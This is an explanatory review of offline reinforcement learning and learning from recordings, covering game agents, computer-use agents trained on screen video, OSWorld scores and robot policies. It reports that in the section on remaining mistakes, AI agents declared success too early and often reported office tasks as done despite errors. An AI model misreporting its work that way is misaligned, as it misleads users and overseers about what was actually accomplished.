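Suppose a position has ten untried actions, each worth 0, and the learner's estimate of each is off by random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The estimates are right on average, but the learner picks the highest, and the highest of ten averages about 1.5. If the best recorded action is worth 1, the learner will abandon it for an untried action worth 0 about 82% of the time. With 1,000 untried actions, the highest estimate averages about 3.2, and StarCraft II offers roughly 10²⁶ possible actions at each step.

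An online learner would try the overrated action, get 0 and lower its estimate, but an offline learner can't try the action, so its estimate stays too high. The formula for Q also passes the inflated value back to every action that leads to this position.

The usual remedy is to keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour, as Dreamer 4's penalty did in Minecraft. Many methods approximate a policy of this form, as Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, describe:

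π(a | s) ∝ μ(a | s) × exp(τ Q(s, a))

Here μ is the behaviour in the log, and τ sets the weight given to the value estimates. Suppose players chose a strong move 1% of the time and an ordinary one 99% of the time, and the strong move is worth 1 point more. With τ = 1, the new policy plays the strong move 2.7% of the time. With τ = 5, it plays it 60% of the time, but any mistake in the estimates also counts five times as much. A move nobody played has μ = 0, so the policy will never play it, however good it is. This protects the learner from its own bad guesses, but it also removes most chances to discover something new.

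Other methods subtract a penalty wherever the learner is uncertain, which can make them too cautious when rewards are rare. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) tests two such methods, MOPO and MOBILE, and both succeeded less than 10% of the time on nearly every task.

### Learning from someone else's practice

In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein linked two kittens so that both saw the same things but only one controlled where they went. Only the kitten in control developed normal vision. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran a similar experiment with networks learning Atari games. Two networks with the same design learned from the same batches of experience in the same order. The active learner chose the moves that produced this experience, while the passive learner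 played only in tests.

Both learners received the actions and rewards, so the passive one was doing offline reinforcement learning on data good enough to teach the active one. The passive learner still generally did far worse across 57 games. After 100 million steps, the two networks preferred different moves in more than 75% of situations, on average.

Starting with a skilled player didn't solve the problem. In another version of the experiment, the researchers trained an agent, copied it and froze the original. The copy kept learning from the original's play. It started out just as good, but its performance fell rapidly in all but the easiest games.

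In Ostrovski and colleagues' explanation, a good player rarely makes bad moves, so the data contains few examples of them. As the passive network adjusts its estimates for common moves, its estimates for rare ones drift, and some eventually rise above the estimate for the best move. The passive learner keeps these mistaken estimates because it never plays the moves and gets the bad results, as the active learner would.

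Several variations support this:

- The gap narrowed when the active learner made more random moves, which gave the passive learner more examples of unusual actions.
- Extra training on the same data made the passive learner worse, so it wasn't simply learning too slowly.
- The passive learner did about as well as the active one when they shared every layer except the last, leaving less of the network free to drift.
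- Taking the targets for its estimates from the active learner stopped the passive learner's values from inflating but barely narrowed the gap. Errors passed back from later estimates therefore made the problem worse without being its main cause.

The gap shrank substantially when 10% to 20% of the passive learner's data came from its own play, and it disappeared at 50%.

The passive learner also did much better when it learned to match the active network's value estimates directly, although a gap remained in some games. Those estimates, like Stockfish's scores, cover every move, including ones the active learner didn't make. Dataset size also matters. The main experiments used only the latest million steps of play, whereas earlier work by Agarwal and colleagues got strong results from a full log of 200 million. A larger dataset helped in the tandem experiment, but mostly by delaying the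 decline. Ostrovski and colleagues conjectured that deep reinforcement learning is unstable on almost any fixed dataset unless something strongly restrains it.

### StarCraft and Go with and without practice

DeepMind's AlphaStar reached grandmaster level at StarCraft II in 2019 by imitating human games and then practising online. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023) tested how far an agent could get without the practice. Its agents trained on the recorded actions of players in the top 22%, taken from about 1.4 million games, or more than 30 years of play. The only reward was the result of each game. The agents couldn't learn from their own games, though the researchers could use test games to choose training settings.

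| Agent | Elo rating | Wins against the built-in bot |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in bot | 1000 | 50% |
| Behavioral cloning | 1380 | 88% |
| Cloning, then extra training on top players' wins | 1485 | 95% |
| Best offline reinforcement learning agent | 1578 | 95% |
| AlphaStar, with online practice | 2968 | 100% |

Offline reinforcement learning put the best agent 198 Elo points above plain cloning, enough to score about 76% against it. The online AlphaStar was another 1,390 points ahead, a gap at which the Elo formula gives the offline agent about one win in 3,000 games. Mathieu and colleagues warn that the two aren't directly comparable, because AlphaStar used a separate network for each of the game's three races and had several orders of magnitude more computing power. But an earlier version of AlphaStar, which also had separate networks and was trained only by cloning, was rated 1545 after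 extra training on stronger games, so most of AlphaStar's lead came after it began to practise.

The successful offline agents cloned the human players, estimated how likely those players were to win from each situation, and used these fixed estimates to make cautious improvements to the clone. When an agent kept updating the estimates to match its own changing policy, its win rate rose at first and then fell. A standard form of offline Q-learning won no games against the built-in bot.

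Conditioning a clone on winning made no noticeable difference. Mathieu and colleagues attribute this to unpredictable opponents and to the fact that such clones cannot combine good play from different games. Winning is also a weak signal when the data include players of very different strength, because a beginner can beat another beginner while playing much worse than a professional who loses.

DeepMind's original Go program, AlphaGo, included a network trained to predict moves in human games, which DeepMind then improved through self-play and combined with search. That was in 2016. A year later, AlphaGo Zero used no human games and started from random moves. After three days of self-play, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. DeepMind also trained a network of the same design to predict human moves. This network predicted them better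 than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero played better within a day of training. Go suits self-play unusually well because a computer can simulate the game perfectly and tell who has won.

### Whether more data is enough

Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, tested whether offline learning simply needed more data. They generated up to a billion steps of simulated robot behaviour for each of four difficult tasks, about 1,000 times the usual amount. Scripts produced the behaviour, for example by moving cubes at random. The researchers also made the problem easier by giving the learners exact positions instead of camera images and testing them only on goals similar to those in the data.

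None of the four standard methods (three offline reinforcement learning methods and one cloning method) solved all four tasks, and all of them failed completely at arranging eight cubes. Performance often levelled off far below 100%. Using a network 35 times larger helped on some tasks, but not enough to master them. The same methods could solve versions with fewer objects, which suggested that task length was the problem.

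Park and colleagues illustrated this with a simulated combination lock. At each position, one of two buttons moves the learner forward and the other sends it back to the start. A standard learner estimates the value of a position from its estimate for the next one, so it inherits any error in that estimate. Xu and colleagues write the error at the start of a task with H steps as a sum:

error at the start = e₀ + e₁ + … + e_{H−1}

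where each e is the mismatch between two neighbouring estimates. If the mismatches are random and typically 0.1 in size, they partly cancel, and the total after 4,096 steps is about 0.1 × √4,096 = 6.4. If they all point the same way, it is about 410. Training reduces each individual mismatch, so it can appear to be going well while the estimate at the start is badly wrong.

One solution is to add up the rewards over 64 recorded steps before using another estimate. This shortens the chain from 4,096 links to 64, so random errors of the same size add up to only 0.8. The values on the lock became much more accurate, and similar changes helped on many of the robot tasks.

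But a longer stretch of recording also includes more of the demonstrator's mistakes. In the airport example, judging the ring road by Ana's whole journey gives 60 minutes instead of 25, so the learner misses the better route. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nidadala and Guthi, 2026) describes an extreme case of the opposite problem, where the segment is too short. Each greedy move earns 1 point, but making even one leads to a penalty of 100 at the end. A learner that counts only the first eleven steps will make the greedy move every time and finish on −89, when avoiding greedy moves would have earned 0. No amount of data fixes this if the learner never looks beyond the segment. A learner that also estimates the value of the position where the segment ends can, in principle, count the penalty against the earlier moves.

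Park and colleagues' method, SHARSA, shortens the task by choosing waypoints. One cloned policy proposes several, a value estimate picks the best, and another cloned policy chooses the actions to reach it. SHARSA was the only method to make real progress on all four tasks, though no method mastered all four. Some of the gain needed no rewards, since splitting an ordinary clone into two levels also helped substantially on some tasks.

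More recent methods adjust how far they follow the recording. *Horizon Adaptive Offline Policy Learning via Value Stitching* (Zheng, Zhan and Yan, 2026) presents a method that learns how far ahead to look and which future situation to aim for. This method outperformed fixed-length methods across 50 simulated tasks. Xu and colleagues' method follows a recorded action only if none of several actions proposed by a clone has a higher estimated value. In practice, 77% of their estimates extended only one step ahead, so the benefit came mainly from choosing when to follow the recording.

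Larger models may help too. *Towards Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Large Decision Models* (2026) reports substantial improvement between 32 million and 308 million parameters, then little more at 736 million. But the largest model was trained with smaller batches, so the plateau may not be a limit of model size.

Xu and colleagues also let their agents practise after the offline phase. These are the average success rates before and after:

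| Simulated task | After offline training | After online practice |
|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a giant maze | 1% | 87% |
| Arranging three cubes | 12% | 54% |
| Humanoid in a medium maze | 56% | 86% |
| Arranging two cubes | 67% | 87% |
| Humanoid in a giant maze | 10% | 28% |
| Handling several household-style objects | 93% | 99% |
| Average | 40% | 74% |

The online phase doubled the number of training steps, so new experience may not explain all of the improvement. Still, practice helped least where the offline agent was already succeeding, and it greatly improved the four-legged robot's performance in the maze, where the agent had learned almost nothing usable from the log alone.

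## Using a computer after watching screen recordings

Unlike the game logs in the last section, which recorded every move and who won, screen recordings on the web rarely include the keys that someone pressed, let alone a score. But people have posted millions of hours of them, from film editing to programming livestreams. In February 2026 Standard Intelligence presented FDM-1, a model that learned to use a computer from these recordings by the method VPT used in Minecraft. The inverse dynamics model described in the introduction first labelled the 11-million-hour corpus. A policy then trained passively on part of it, without rewards, to predict the next key press or mouse movement.

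### Working out which keys someone pressed

A screen recording hides much less than a film of a cyclist does. A key is either up or down, the cursor shows where the mouse went, and the same input in the same situation nearly always has the same effect.

Some actions leave no trace at the time, though. Pressing Cmd+C to copy a paragraph usually changes nothing on the screen. Only when the paragraph appears somewhere else, all at once, can a viewer tell that the person must have copied it. The labelling model therefore needs later frames as well as earlier ones. It works in rounds:

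1. It receives a clip with every action blanked out, and guesses all the actions.
2. It keeps the guesses it is most confident about.
3. It guesses the rest again, using the ones it kept as clues, and repeats this until no blanks remain.

An earlier version also took the whole clip as input but didn't fill in the labels this way, and it constantly made typing errors. This is probably because guesses that are each plausible can combine into a wrong answer. If a blurred word could be "cat" or "dog", guessing each letter separately might produce "cog".

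The policy receives only the frames and actions up to the present. It chooses each mouse movement from 49 step sizes in each direction, fine for small movements and coarse for large ones, much as a language model chooses the next word from a fixed vocabulary. Its context is also far longer than VPT's, which was six seconds. FDM-1 compresses nearly two hours of video into a million tokens, and Standard Intelligence says an ordinary vision-language model would use that many on one minute.

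The policy was trained without any lag, so even a small delay between capturing the screen and acting can cause distribution shift. The engineers therefore cut that delay to 11 milliseconds.

### What FDM-1 did

Standard Intelligence showed FDM-1 doing three different things. In the 3D modelling program Blender, it made a gear by pulling out faces from a polygon. In a mock banking app, it found a bug by visiting as many of the app's states as it could. It also steered a real car around a block in San Francisco.

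The Blender demonstration used a "forking" virtual machine, a simulated computer that engineers can freeze and copy at any moment. Copying lets a model make many attempts from the same point. According to *FDM-1 Tutorial* (2026), a page in a directory of AI tools, the demonstration saved checkpoints after successful operations, such as selecting or extruding a face. If that is right, something outside the policy was choosing which attempts to keep. The difference could be enormous. Suppose a job has 20 steps and the policy gets each one right half the time. It would finish an unaided run about once in a million attempts, but with a checkpoint after every success it would need only about 40 tries at single steps. So the gear is good evidence that FDM-1 can perform the individual operations, and weak evidence that it can chain them together. (Standard Intelligence doesn't mention forking for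 the other two demonstrations.)

To drive the car, the model needed less than an hour of extra driving data. It steered through a web interface with the arrow keys, choosing left, right or nothing. Before it had learned much from the new data, it predicted the driver's choice 50% of the time, much more often than a model with the same video encoder but no pretraining on internet video. It also improved faster than that model as the driving data grew. Prediction accuracy can be a poor guide to driving ability, as the GTA V policies showed, so the trip around the block is better evidence. But Standard Intelligence doesn't report how many attempts failed or how often a human intervened.

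The most informative result compares two sources of data. The company trained versions of the policy on contractors' recordings, with their true actions, and on machine-labelled video, then ran each version 5,000 times per task:

- Machine-labelled video did better for hitting targets with the mouse, manipulating an interface and a test of memory for symbols.
- On typing and verbal tasks, the policy also improved with machine-labelled video, but more slowly than with contractor data. Standard Intelligence blames errors in the labels.

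The contractor runs ended early because they started to repeat their data, so machine labelling's advantage comes partly from supplying more data. All these tests are internal and don't show how FDM-1 compares with other computer-use models. Standard Intelligence has since raised $75 million and expects its approach to reach superhuman performance on general computer tasks.

### Tutorial videos on a public benchmark

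Other groups have tested similar methods on OSWorld, a set of 369 tasks on a working Ubuntu desktop. A program checks the result of each task, so an agent that clicks sensibly but doesn't save the file scores zero. Unless stated otherwise, the scores below are for OSWorld-Verified, a version with repaired tasks and checks.

*VideoAgentTrek* turned 39,000 YouTube tutorials into 1.52 million steps. The model that labelled the steps was trained on 154 hours of recordings with logged mouse and keyboard events. On new recordings, it found 76% of clicks but only 8% of individual key presses, which may barely change the screen. This fits FDM-1's slower progress at typing.

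A 7-billion-parameter model was trained first on these steps, then on a smaller set of human demonstrations. It completed 15.8% of tasks with a limit of 50 actions per task. Training on the human demonstrations alone gave 9.3%, and training with half the video gave 13.3%. Raising the limit from 20 actions to 50 helped only the model trained with video, perhaps because the videos contained much longer sequences.

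People performed the actions in those videos, but GPT-5 wrote part of the training data, so the result depends partly on distillation. For each step, GPT-5 wrote a short note on what the person was trying to do, based on the action, the screen before and after it, and what the presenter said around that time.

*Watch and Learn* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025) used a program instead of human demonstrators to collect examples for its labeller. The program visited live web pages, clicked and typed, and recorded about 600,000 pairs of screens with the action between them. It received no reward, and, as with Mirror in Minecraft, its actions didn't have to achieve anything to be useful examples. The labeller then turned 53,125 tutorials into demonstrations for policies to imitate.

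They also relabelled the same videos with an existing method, which uses a computer-use agent to guess the actions. This isolates the effect of label quality:

| Model and test | No extra training | Existing labels (72% accurate) | New labels (92% accurate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, OSWorld, 50 actions | 1.9% | 5.4% | 13.0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, OSWorld, 50 actions | 27.3% | 23.8% | 31.1% |
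| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, Windows tasks, 15 actions | 18.1% | 12.9% | 24.0% |

Even poor labels improved the general-purpose Qwen model, but they made UI-TARS, which was already a specialised computer-use agent, worse. The accuracy figures come from web pages rather than the tutorials themselves, so accuracy on desktop programs may be lower.

Tutorials can help a model without any training. Song and colleagues also gave OpenAI's o3 relevant tutorials to consult during a task. Video frames alone did not change its score of 21.8%. Adding the actions raised it to 23.0%, and adding written reasons for the actions raised it to 24.3%. The total gain was about nine tasks, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet also did best with the reasons included.

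### Recording the reasons as well as the actions

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *OPENCUA*, collected demonstrations directly from hundreds of people, who installed a recorder on their own computers and carried out tasks averaging 18.6 steps. The researchers merged thousands of mouse movements and key events into actions such as "click here" or "type this text".

The researchers paired each click with a screenshot taken before the mouse began to move. A screenshot from just before the click would have caused the brake-light problem again, because the cursor would already be on the button and a model could learn to click wherever the cursor is. In use, the cursor would not be there until the model moved it.

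Training directly on 27,000 of these demonstrations gave a success rate of only 4.4%. A version trained on about as many demonstrations, with written reasoning at each step and several other improvements, reached 18.5%. In a more controlled comparison, richer reasoning that reviewed earlier steps raised the score from 11.5% to 15.3%. A recording of clicks leaves out much of what the person was thinking, though Song and colleagues still saw large gains from training their policies on only screens and actions.

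Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the reasoning and looked for the mistakes that Wang and colleagues had deliberately left in the human demonstrations. Training skipped the mistaken actions, but the reasoning for later steps could include what had gone wrong and how to fix it. The learner so saw examples of recovery, as with the noisy demonstrations in the driving section. It trained without rewards or practice, but its skill came from Claude as well as from the human recordings.

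### Comparison with systems that used reinforcement learning

The scores in the table all use a limit of 50 actions. ByteDance's UI-TARS-1.5, OpenAI's CUA and Claude 4 Sonnet were also trained with reinforcement learning, but their developers have not published enough to show how much of that training took place on a live computer.

| System | Training for computer use | Success | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
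| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Tutorial videos | 13.0% | Song and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Tutorial videos, then human demonstrations | 15.8% | *VideoAgentTrek* |
| OpenCUA-7B | Human demonstrations with written reasoning | 28.1% | Wang and colleagues |
| OpenCUA-32B | Human demonstrations with written reasoning | 34.1% | Wang and colleagues |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | Includes reinforcement learning | 27.3% | Wang and colleagues |
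| OpenAI CUA | Includes reinforcement learning | 31.3% | Wang and colleagues |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Includes reinforcement learning | 43.9% | Wang and colleagues |

In 2025, imitation could match some systems that had also used reinforcement learning. OpenCUA-7B matched the UI-TARS model of the same size, and OpenCUA-32B scored slightly higher than OpenAI's CUA. OpenCUA-7B also scored much higher than the two video-trained systems, which started from the same Qwen model, but it had true action labels and far more training. The table doesn't compare any model before and after reinforcement learning, so it can't show how much reinforcement learning added.

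Success rates over repeated attempts hint at how much reinforcement learning might add. With three tries at each task, OpenCUA-32B succeeded at least once on 45.6% of them, compared with about 34% for a single try. A smaller version went from 18.4% with one try to 39.2% with 16. The gains come from tasks the model can do but doesn't do reliably, where reinforcement learning has successes to strengthen.

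Scores have since risen far above those in the table. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) reports 83.4% on OSWorld for Claude Opus 5. In August 2026, an agent from the Chinese company Shizai topped the leaderboard with 90.2%, according to *中国智能体登顶OSWorld 90.2%成功率拿下双项冠军* (赵, 2026). That entry was an agent framework, so some of its success may come from its scaffold, the ordinary code that calls the model repeatedly and carries out or checks its output. On the newer OSWorld 2.0, *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark* (Cross, 2026) reports 73% for Simular's agent Sai and 62.57% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These results don't separate the effects of better prediction, practice and scaffolds. In the comparisons above, no published system that learned only from recordings comes close to these scores.

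### The mistakes that remain after imitation

Wang and colleagues went through OpenCUA's failures and found several kinds:

- Missing knowledge: the agent didn't know the spreadsheet function VLOOKUP, and filled blank cells one at a time because it didn't know the command for filling them together.
- Imprecise pointing: to make the 2 in "H2O" a subscript, it had to select a single character, and it often selected its neighbours too.
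- Repetition: when an action had no visible effect, it might try the same action again and again.
- Stopping at the wrong time: it sometimes carried on after finishing, or declared success too early.
- Losing track: tasks that needed more than 30 to 50 actions, such as sorting a desktop full of files by their contents, were still difficult.

More recordings could plausibly fix the first two. The others depend more on noticing the results of one's own actions. Raising the limit from 50 actions to 100 added less than a point to OpenCUA-32B's score. Claude 4 Sonnet's score fell slightly, so reinforcement learning had not made that system good at using extra actions either.

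OpenCUA and OpenAI's CUA differ most clearly in how well they judge when to stop. Wang and colleagues compared them step by step on recorded tasks. OpenCUA-32B was better at pointing actions such as clicks (81.9% correct against 71.7%) and at keyboard actions (66.1% against 57.3%), partly because it had trained on similar data. But it chose the right moment to stop only 55.7% of the time, compared with 80.0% for OpenAI's CUA. A demonstration contains many clicks but only one ending, so imitation gives a model little practice at judging when a task is done. Rewarding completed tasks trains that judgement directly, which may explain the gap.

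OpenCUA was also sensitive to tiny changes. In one test, the smaller version always took its most likely action, and the starting screens differed between runs only in details such as the date. It succeeded on 20.1% of tasks in a single run, but on 38.6% at least once in 16 runs. Forgetting to click "Save" could turn a correct solution into a failure.

The strongest current agents make fewer mistakes, but some of the same kinds remain. On Dong's test, which checks over 2,800 intermediate goals, models still misclick and take irrelevant actions, and Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7%. In Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026), the best models scored 98% on 52 simpler tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, using only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. Most of the lost points came from misreading values on the screen, and the models usually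 reported the work as done anyway.

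## Robots trained on demonstrations and video

Anyone who repeats the clicks in a screen recording gets roughly the same result, because one mouse works much like another. A film of someone folding a shirt is less useful to a robot. It shows hands that the robot doesn't have, and it leaves out how hard the fingers pinched the cloth. Robot developers therefore combine three sources of skill:

- Teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot through a task while a computer records the camera images and the motor commands.
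- Video of people or other robots, which is far more plentiful but contains no commands for the robot in question.
- The robot's own attempts, which show what its actions really do, but which need someone to watch the robot and put everything back afterwards.

### From an instruction to a movement

Many general-purpose robot policies are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. Developers take a model that already handles images and text, and train it further to produce movements. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe one from the company Physical Intelligence, built on the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. If someone asks its two-armed robot for an espresso, the following happens:

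1. Three cameras, one between the arms and one on each wrist, supply images. The robot also supplies its joint angles and the positions of its grippers.
2. The model combines these with the instruction and writes a phrase for the next subtask, such as "pick up the coffee cup".
3. A separate set of 860 million weights, called the action expert, produces a short sequence of joint angles and gripper commands, with 50 steps for each second of movement.
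4. The arms carry out the sequence, the cameras supply new images, and the cycle repeats. The subtask changes less often than the movements.

The action expert uses flow matching, which gradually turns random numbers into a movement. Dreamer 4 generated video frames in a similar way.

Flow matching helps when there are several good ways to do something. If half the demonstrators reach round the left of a vase and half round the right, a network that predicts the average movement will hit the vase. Flow matching can produce a movement that goes round one side or the other.

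An ordinary VLA learns all this by behavioral cloning. Physical Intelligence used tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many kinds of robots, along with images and text from the web. People produced the behaviour, and the controls recorded the actions directly, so the company didn't need an inverse dynamics model.

Zheng, Marri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Failing Forward* that most recorded robot demonstrations are successful runs in confined settings, so the policy, like one trained on recordings of good drivers, has few examples of how to recover after a small slip. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) add in *Scaling by Diversified Experience for Vision-Language-Action Models* that the training objective rewards matching the expert at each step, whereas folding a shirt depends on hundreds of actions working together.

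### A million hours of video and 62 hours of robot

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's *V-JEPA 2*, a network with about a billion parameters, on more than a million hours of internet video, including YouTube tutorials, before giving it any robot data. They hid parts of each clip and trained the network to predict a summary of the hidden parts rather than their pixels. The summary was a list of numbers that a slowly updated copy of the network had computed from the full clip. The network could therefore ignore unpredictable details, such as the position of every blade of grass in a field, and concentrate on things like the path of a moving object.

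The network's training so far had included no information about what a robot's commands do. The researchers therefore froze it and trained a second network, also passively, on under 62 hours of recordings of a teleoperated robot arm. This 300-million-parameter network predicts the next summary from the current one and an action, which the researchers calculated from the gripper's movement between frames. The recordings included both successful and failed attempts, but the network received no rewards and no labels distinguishing them.

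The result is a world model, so it still needs a way to choose actions. A planning program does this with a picture of the goal:

1. It draws many random sequences of actions, each of which can move the gripper by at most about 13 cm.
2. The world model predicts the summary that would follow each sequence, and the program measures how far this is from the goal:

   distance = ‖ predicted summary − summary of the goal picture ‖

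3. The program draws new sequences that resemble the best ones, and repeats this several times.
4. The arm carries out only the first action, then the program starts again from a new camera image.

This worked without further training on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the recordings. In three reaching tests, the gripper got within 4 cm of its target. The arm could also pick up unfamiliar objects and move them, but only after people supplied two intermediate pictures, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination. The program moved from one picture to the next on a fixed schedule, so people had done the planning that a longer task requires, as they had with Dreamer 4's list of instructions.

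### DreamZero

NVIDIA's DreamZero chooses actions without this kind of search. In *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026) started with a 14-billion-parameter model that generates video from a picture and a text prompt. They trained it to generate the next 1.6 seconds of a robot's camera images together with the commands that would produce them. Like Mirror, the Minecraft agent, DreamZero generates a video of what should happen and guesses the actions behind it, but it does both in one network. After each movement, real camera images replace the generated ones, so errors in the video don't build up.

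Generating video is slow, and an unoptimised version of the model took 5.7 seconds to plan those 1.6 seconds of movement. Ye and colleagues cut the planning time to 0.15 seconds, partly by training the model to finalise its actions while the video is still mostly noise.

People teleoperated the main robot, the two-armed AgiBot G1, for about 500 hours in 22 places such as homes, restaurants and offices. The researchers compared DreamZero with two leading VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.6, which had already trained on thousands of hours of data from other robots before training on the same 500 hours. The tests took place in new surroundings with new objects, and the scores include partial credit for unfinished tasks. A second version of DreamZero learned from a public dataset to control a single Franka arm.

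| Robot and tasks | DreamZero | Best VLA |
|---|---|---|
| AgiBot, tasks in the training data | 62.2% | 27.4% |
| AgiBot, tasks absent from it | 39.5% | 16.3% |
| Franka, tasks absent from its data | 49% | 33% |

DreamZero scored 2.3 and 2.4 times as high as the best VLA on the AgiBot, and about 1.5 times as high on the Franka. Partial credit raises these scores considerably. On the Franka's unfamiliar tasks, DreamZero completed the task in 22.5% of its attempts, compared with 12.5% for the better of the two VLAs.

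Ye and colleagues also trained VLAs on the 500 hours without any earlier robot data, starting from the usual training on images and text, and these scored close to zero. Larger versions did no better on simple pick-and-place tasks, often hovering near an object without touching it. Starting from video prediction therefore made these recordings usable when starting from images and text did not. The advantage was smaller for tasks with many repetitive demonstrations. After 33 hours of shirt folding or 40 hours of table clearing, VLAs with earlier robot training did about as well as DreamZero.

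DreamZero could also learn from video without recorded actions. The researchers added 12 minutes of video of people performing nine unfamiliar tasks, and the AgiBot's average score on those tasks rose from 38.3% to 54.3%. Using 20 minutes of video from another robot, the two-armed YAM, instead raised it to 55.4%. Each score has a standard error of 8 to 10 points, so these gains are promising but far from certain.

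DreamZero needed only 30 minutes of "play" data to control the YAM robot itself. The data consisted of 55 recorded runs covering 11 tasks, so the training was still passive. Afterwards the robot could follow instructions about objects missing from those runs, including pumpkins and teddy bears. Both robots have two arms with similar grippers, which helped. Ye and colleagues suggest that the model had already learned how objects move and only had to learn which commands would make the new arms follow the video.

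Most of DreamZero's failures began with a bad video prediction, which the robot then followed accurately. It also struggles with tasks that need sub-centimetre precision, such as inserting a key, and its memory covers only about six seconds.

### Why text has taught machines more than video

Sergey Levine, a robotics researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, asked in the essay *Language Models in Plato's Cave* (2025) why models had learned so much less from predicting video than from predicting text. Video contains far more information about the physical world, but Levine argues that models learn more from text because it is a product of human thought. A model that learns to predict explanations and arguments picks up some of the reasoning that people used to write them. Video mostly shows the world itself, so a model that predicts it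 would have to discover that reasoning on its own. Levine concludes that language models have copied much of what people worked out, without acquiring the human ability to learn it from experience.

If the claim is about physical skill, DreamZero is evidence against it. With the same 500 hours of robot data, a model that had learned to predict video could handle objects, but models that had learned from images and text could not. The Minecraft results also count against it, since Gemma 3 was a worse starting point than a model trained to predict Minecraft video.

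The claim is much better supported if it is about reasoning. V-JEPA 2 could reach for a cup, but people had to choose its intermediate goals. Ye and colleagues say DreamZero needs either a separate planner or a much longer memory to carry out long tasks reliably. The training videos also contained the results of human thought. V-JEPA 2's training set included tutorials, in which someone had already chosen a sensible order for the steps, and DreamZero's video model had learned to follow written prompts.

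Better video may not be enough even for physical skill. Zhen, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Action Images* that a model can generate convincing video of an unfamiliar place and still fail to act there. They blame the separate module that many systems use to turn video into commands, which also has to generalise and often doesn't. Their system instead draws each action as three coloured blobs in the camera image, marking the gripper's position and orientation, so the video model can produce actions as more video. On tasks without task-specific training, they report the best success rates among the systems they tested, which suggests that part of video's apparent weakness comes from how developers connect it to the robot.

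### Practice on the real robot

Levine is also a co-author of *π∗0.6*, which adds the robot's own attempts to a VLA's training data. Amin and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on demonstrations of one task, such as making espresso. The robot then tried the task. People marked each attempt as a success or failure, and sometimes took over the controls to correct a mistake, much as the expert does in DAgger.

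A second network, the value network, learned to predict how many steps remained until the task was finished. It gave each short stretch of movement a score, called its advantage:

advantage = rewards during the stretch + value afterwards − value before

The reward is −1 per step, so the value is minus the expected number of remaining steps, with a large extra penalty for failure. Suppose the network predicts that making an espresso will take another 3,000 steps, or one minute. If one second (50 steps) later it predicts only 2,850 more, the advantage is −50 − 2,850 + 3,000 = +100. If the robot instead fumbles the cup and the estimate rises to 3,200, the advantage is −250.

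Each movement is then labelled "Advantage: positive" if its score is above a threshold and "Advantage: negative" if not. Human corrections also count as positive. The policy trains on all the movements, good and bad, along with their labels. When the robot is working, the policy is always given the positive label. In StarCraft, telling a clone to play like a winner made no noticeable difference, possibly because one label covered a whole game. Here each movement has its own label, so a good grasp can count as positive even if the robot drops the cup later.

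On the two hardest tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry, practice more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Much of the improvement must have come from speed. If the failure rate falls from 40% to 20%, successes per attempt rise by only a third, so the robot would have to work 1.5 times as fast to double its successes per hour. Human corrections alone probably wouldn't have produced this speedup. Amin and colleagues note that taking over from the robot is disruptive, and that even experts can't use it to improve subtle qualities such as overall speed.

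The trained robots made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption. They also assembled boxes that a factory used for real packaging. The robots had to practise each task, but even one round often improved their performance substantially. Other groups have since used the method, and *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study of collective learning across 96 robots, uses an adapted version as a baseline.

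Practice can also damage a policy. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning on real robots to raise success rates by up to 15 percentage points on tasks such as shirt folding. To keep the policy stable, they mixed each batch of the robot's attempts with similar moments from human demonstrations and trained the policy to copy the human actions from those moments. The penalty for drifting from human play also kept the Minecraft policy stable.

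### Why world models need to see failures

Real attempts are expensive, so it would help if a robot could practise inside a world model. But *VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that existing world models predicted success too often. People giving demonstrations rarely let a block slip or miss the bowl with a scoop. In their recordings, the object usually rises after the gripper closes, so a model trained on them may predict that it will rise even when the grip is bad.

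To measure this, the researchers took 50 clips in which a robot handled something, 30 of them successes and 20 failures. They fed the recorded actions into a world model called Ctrl-World and checked whether it predicted the right outcome:

| Extra training for the world model | Real successes predicted correctly | Real failures predicted as successes |
|---|---|---|
| Expert demonstrations | 28 of 30 | 11 of 20 |
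| Demonstrations and the policy's own attempts | 26 of 30 | 1 of 20 |

These errors matter when a policy practises inside a model. Suppose a policy that succeeds 40% of the time makes 100 practice attempts inside the first model. The model would show about 37 of the 40 real successes as successes, but also about 33 of the 60 failures. Nearly half of the apparent successes would therefore be failures, compared with about 8% in the second model.

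Guo and colleagues used the better world model to train a robot arm on five kinds of task, such as scooping peanuts, opening a book and drawing a circle. They started with π0.5, trained further on 25 demonstrations for each kind of task, and then repeated this cycle twice:

1. The arm tried each kind of task 50 times, and a person recorded whether it succeeded.
2. The world model trained on all of these attempts, including the failures.
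3. The policy practised 500 times per kind of task inside the world model, while a vision-language model judged the results.
4. The policy trained to copy its own successes, both real and imagined.

Success rose by 39.2 percentage points over the starting policy. A simpler method, which copied only the successes from the same number of real attempts, raised it by 27.6 points without the world model. The imagined attempts added the other 11.6 points, but they were accurate enough to use only after the arm had failed in real attempts.

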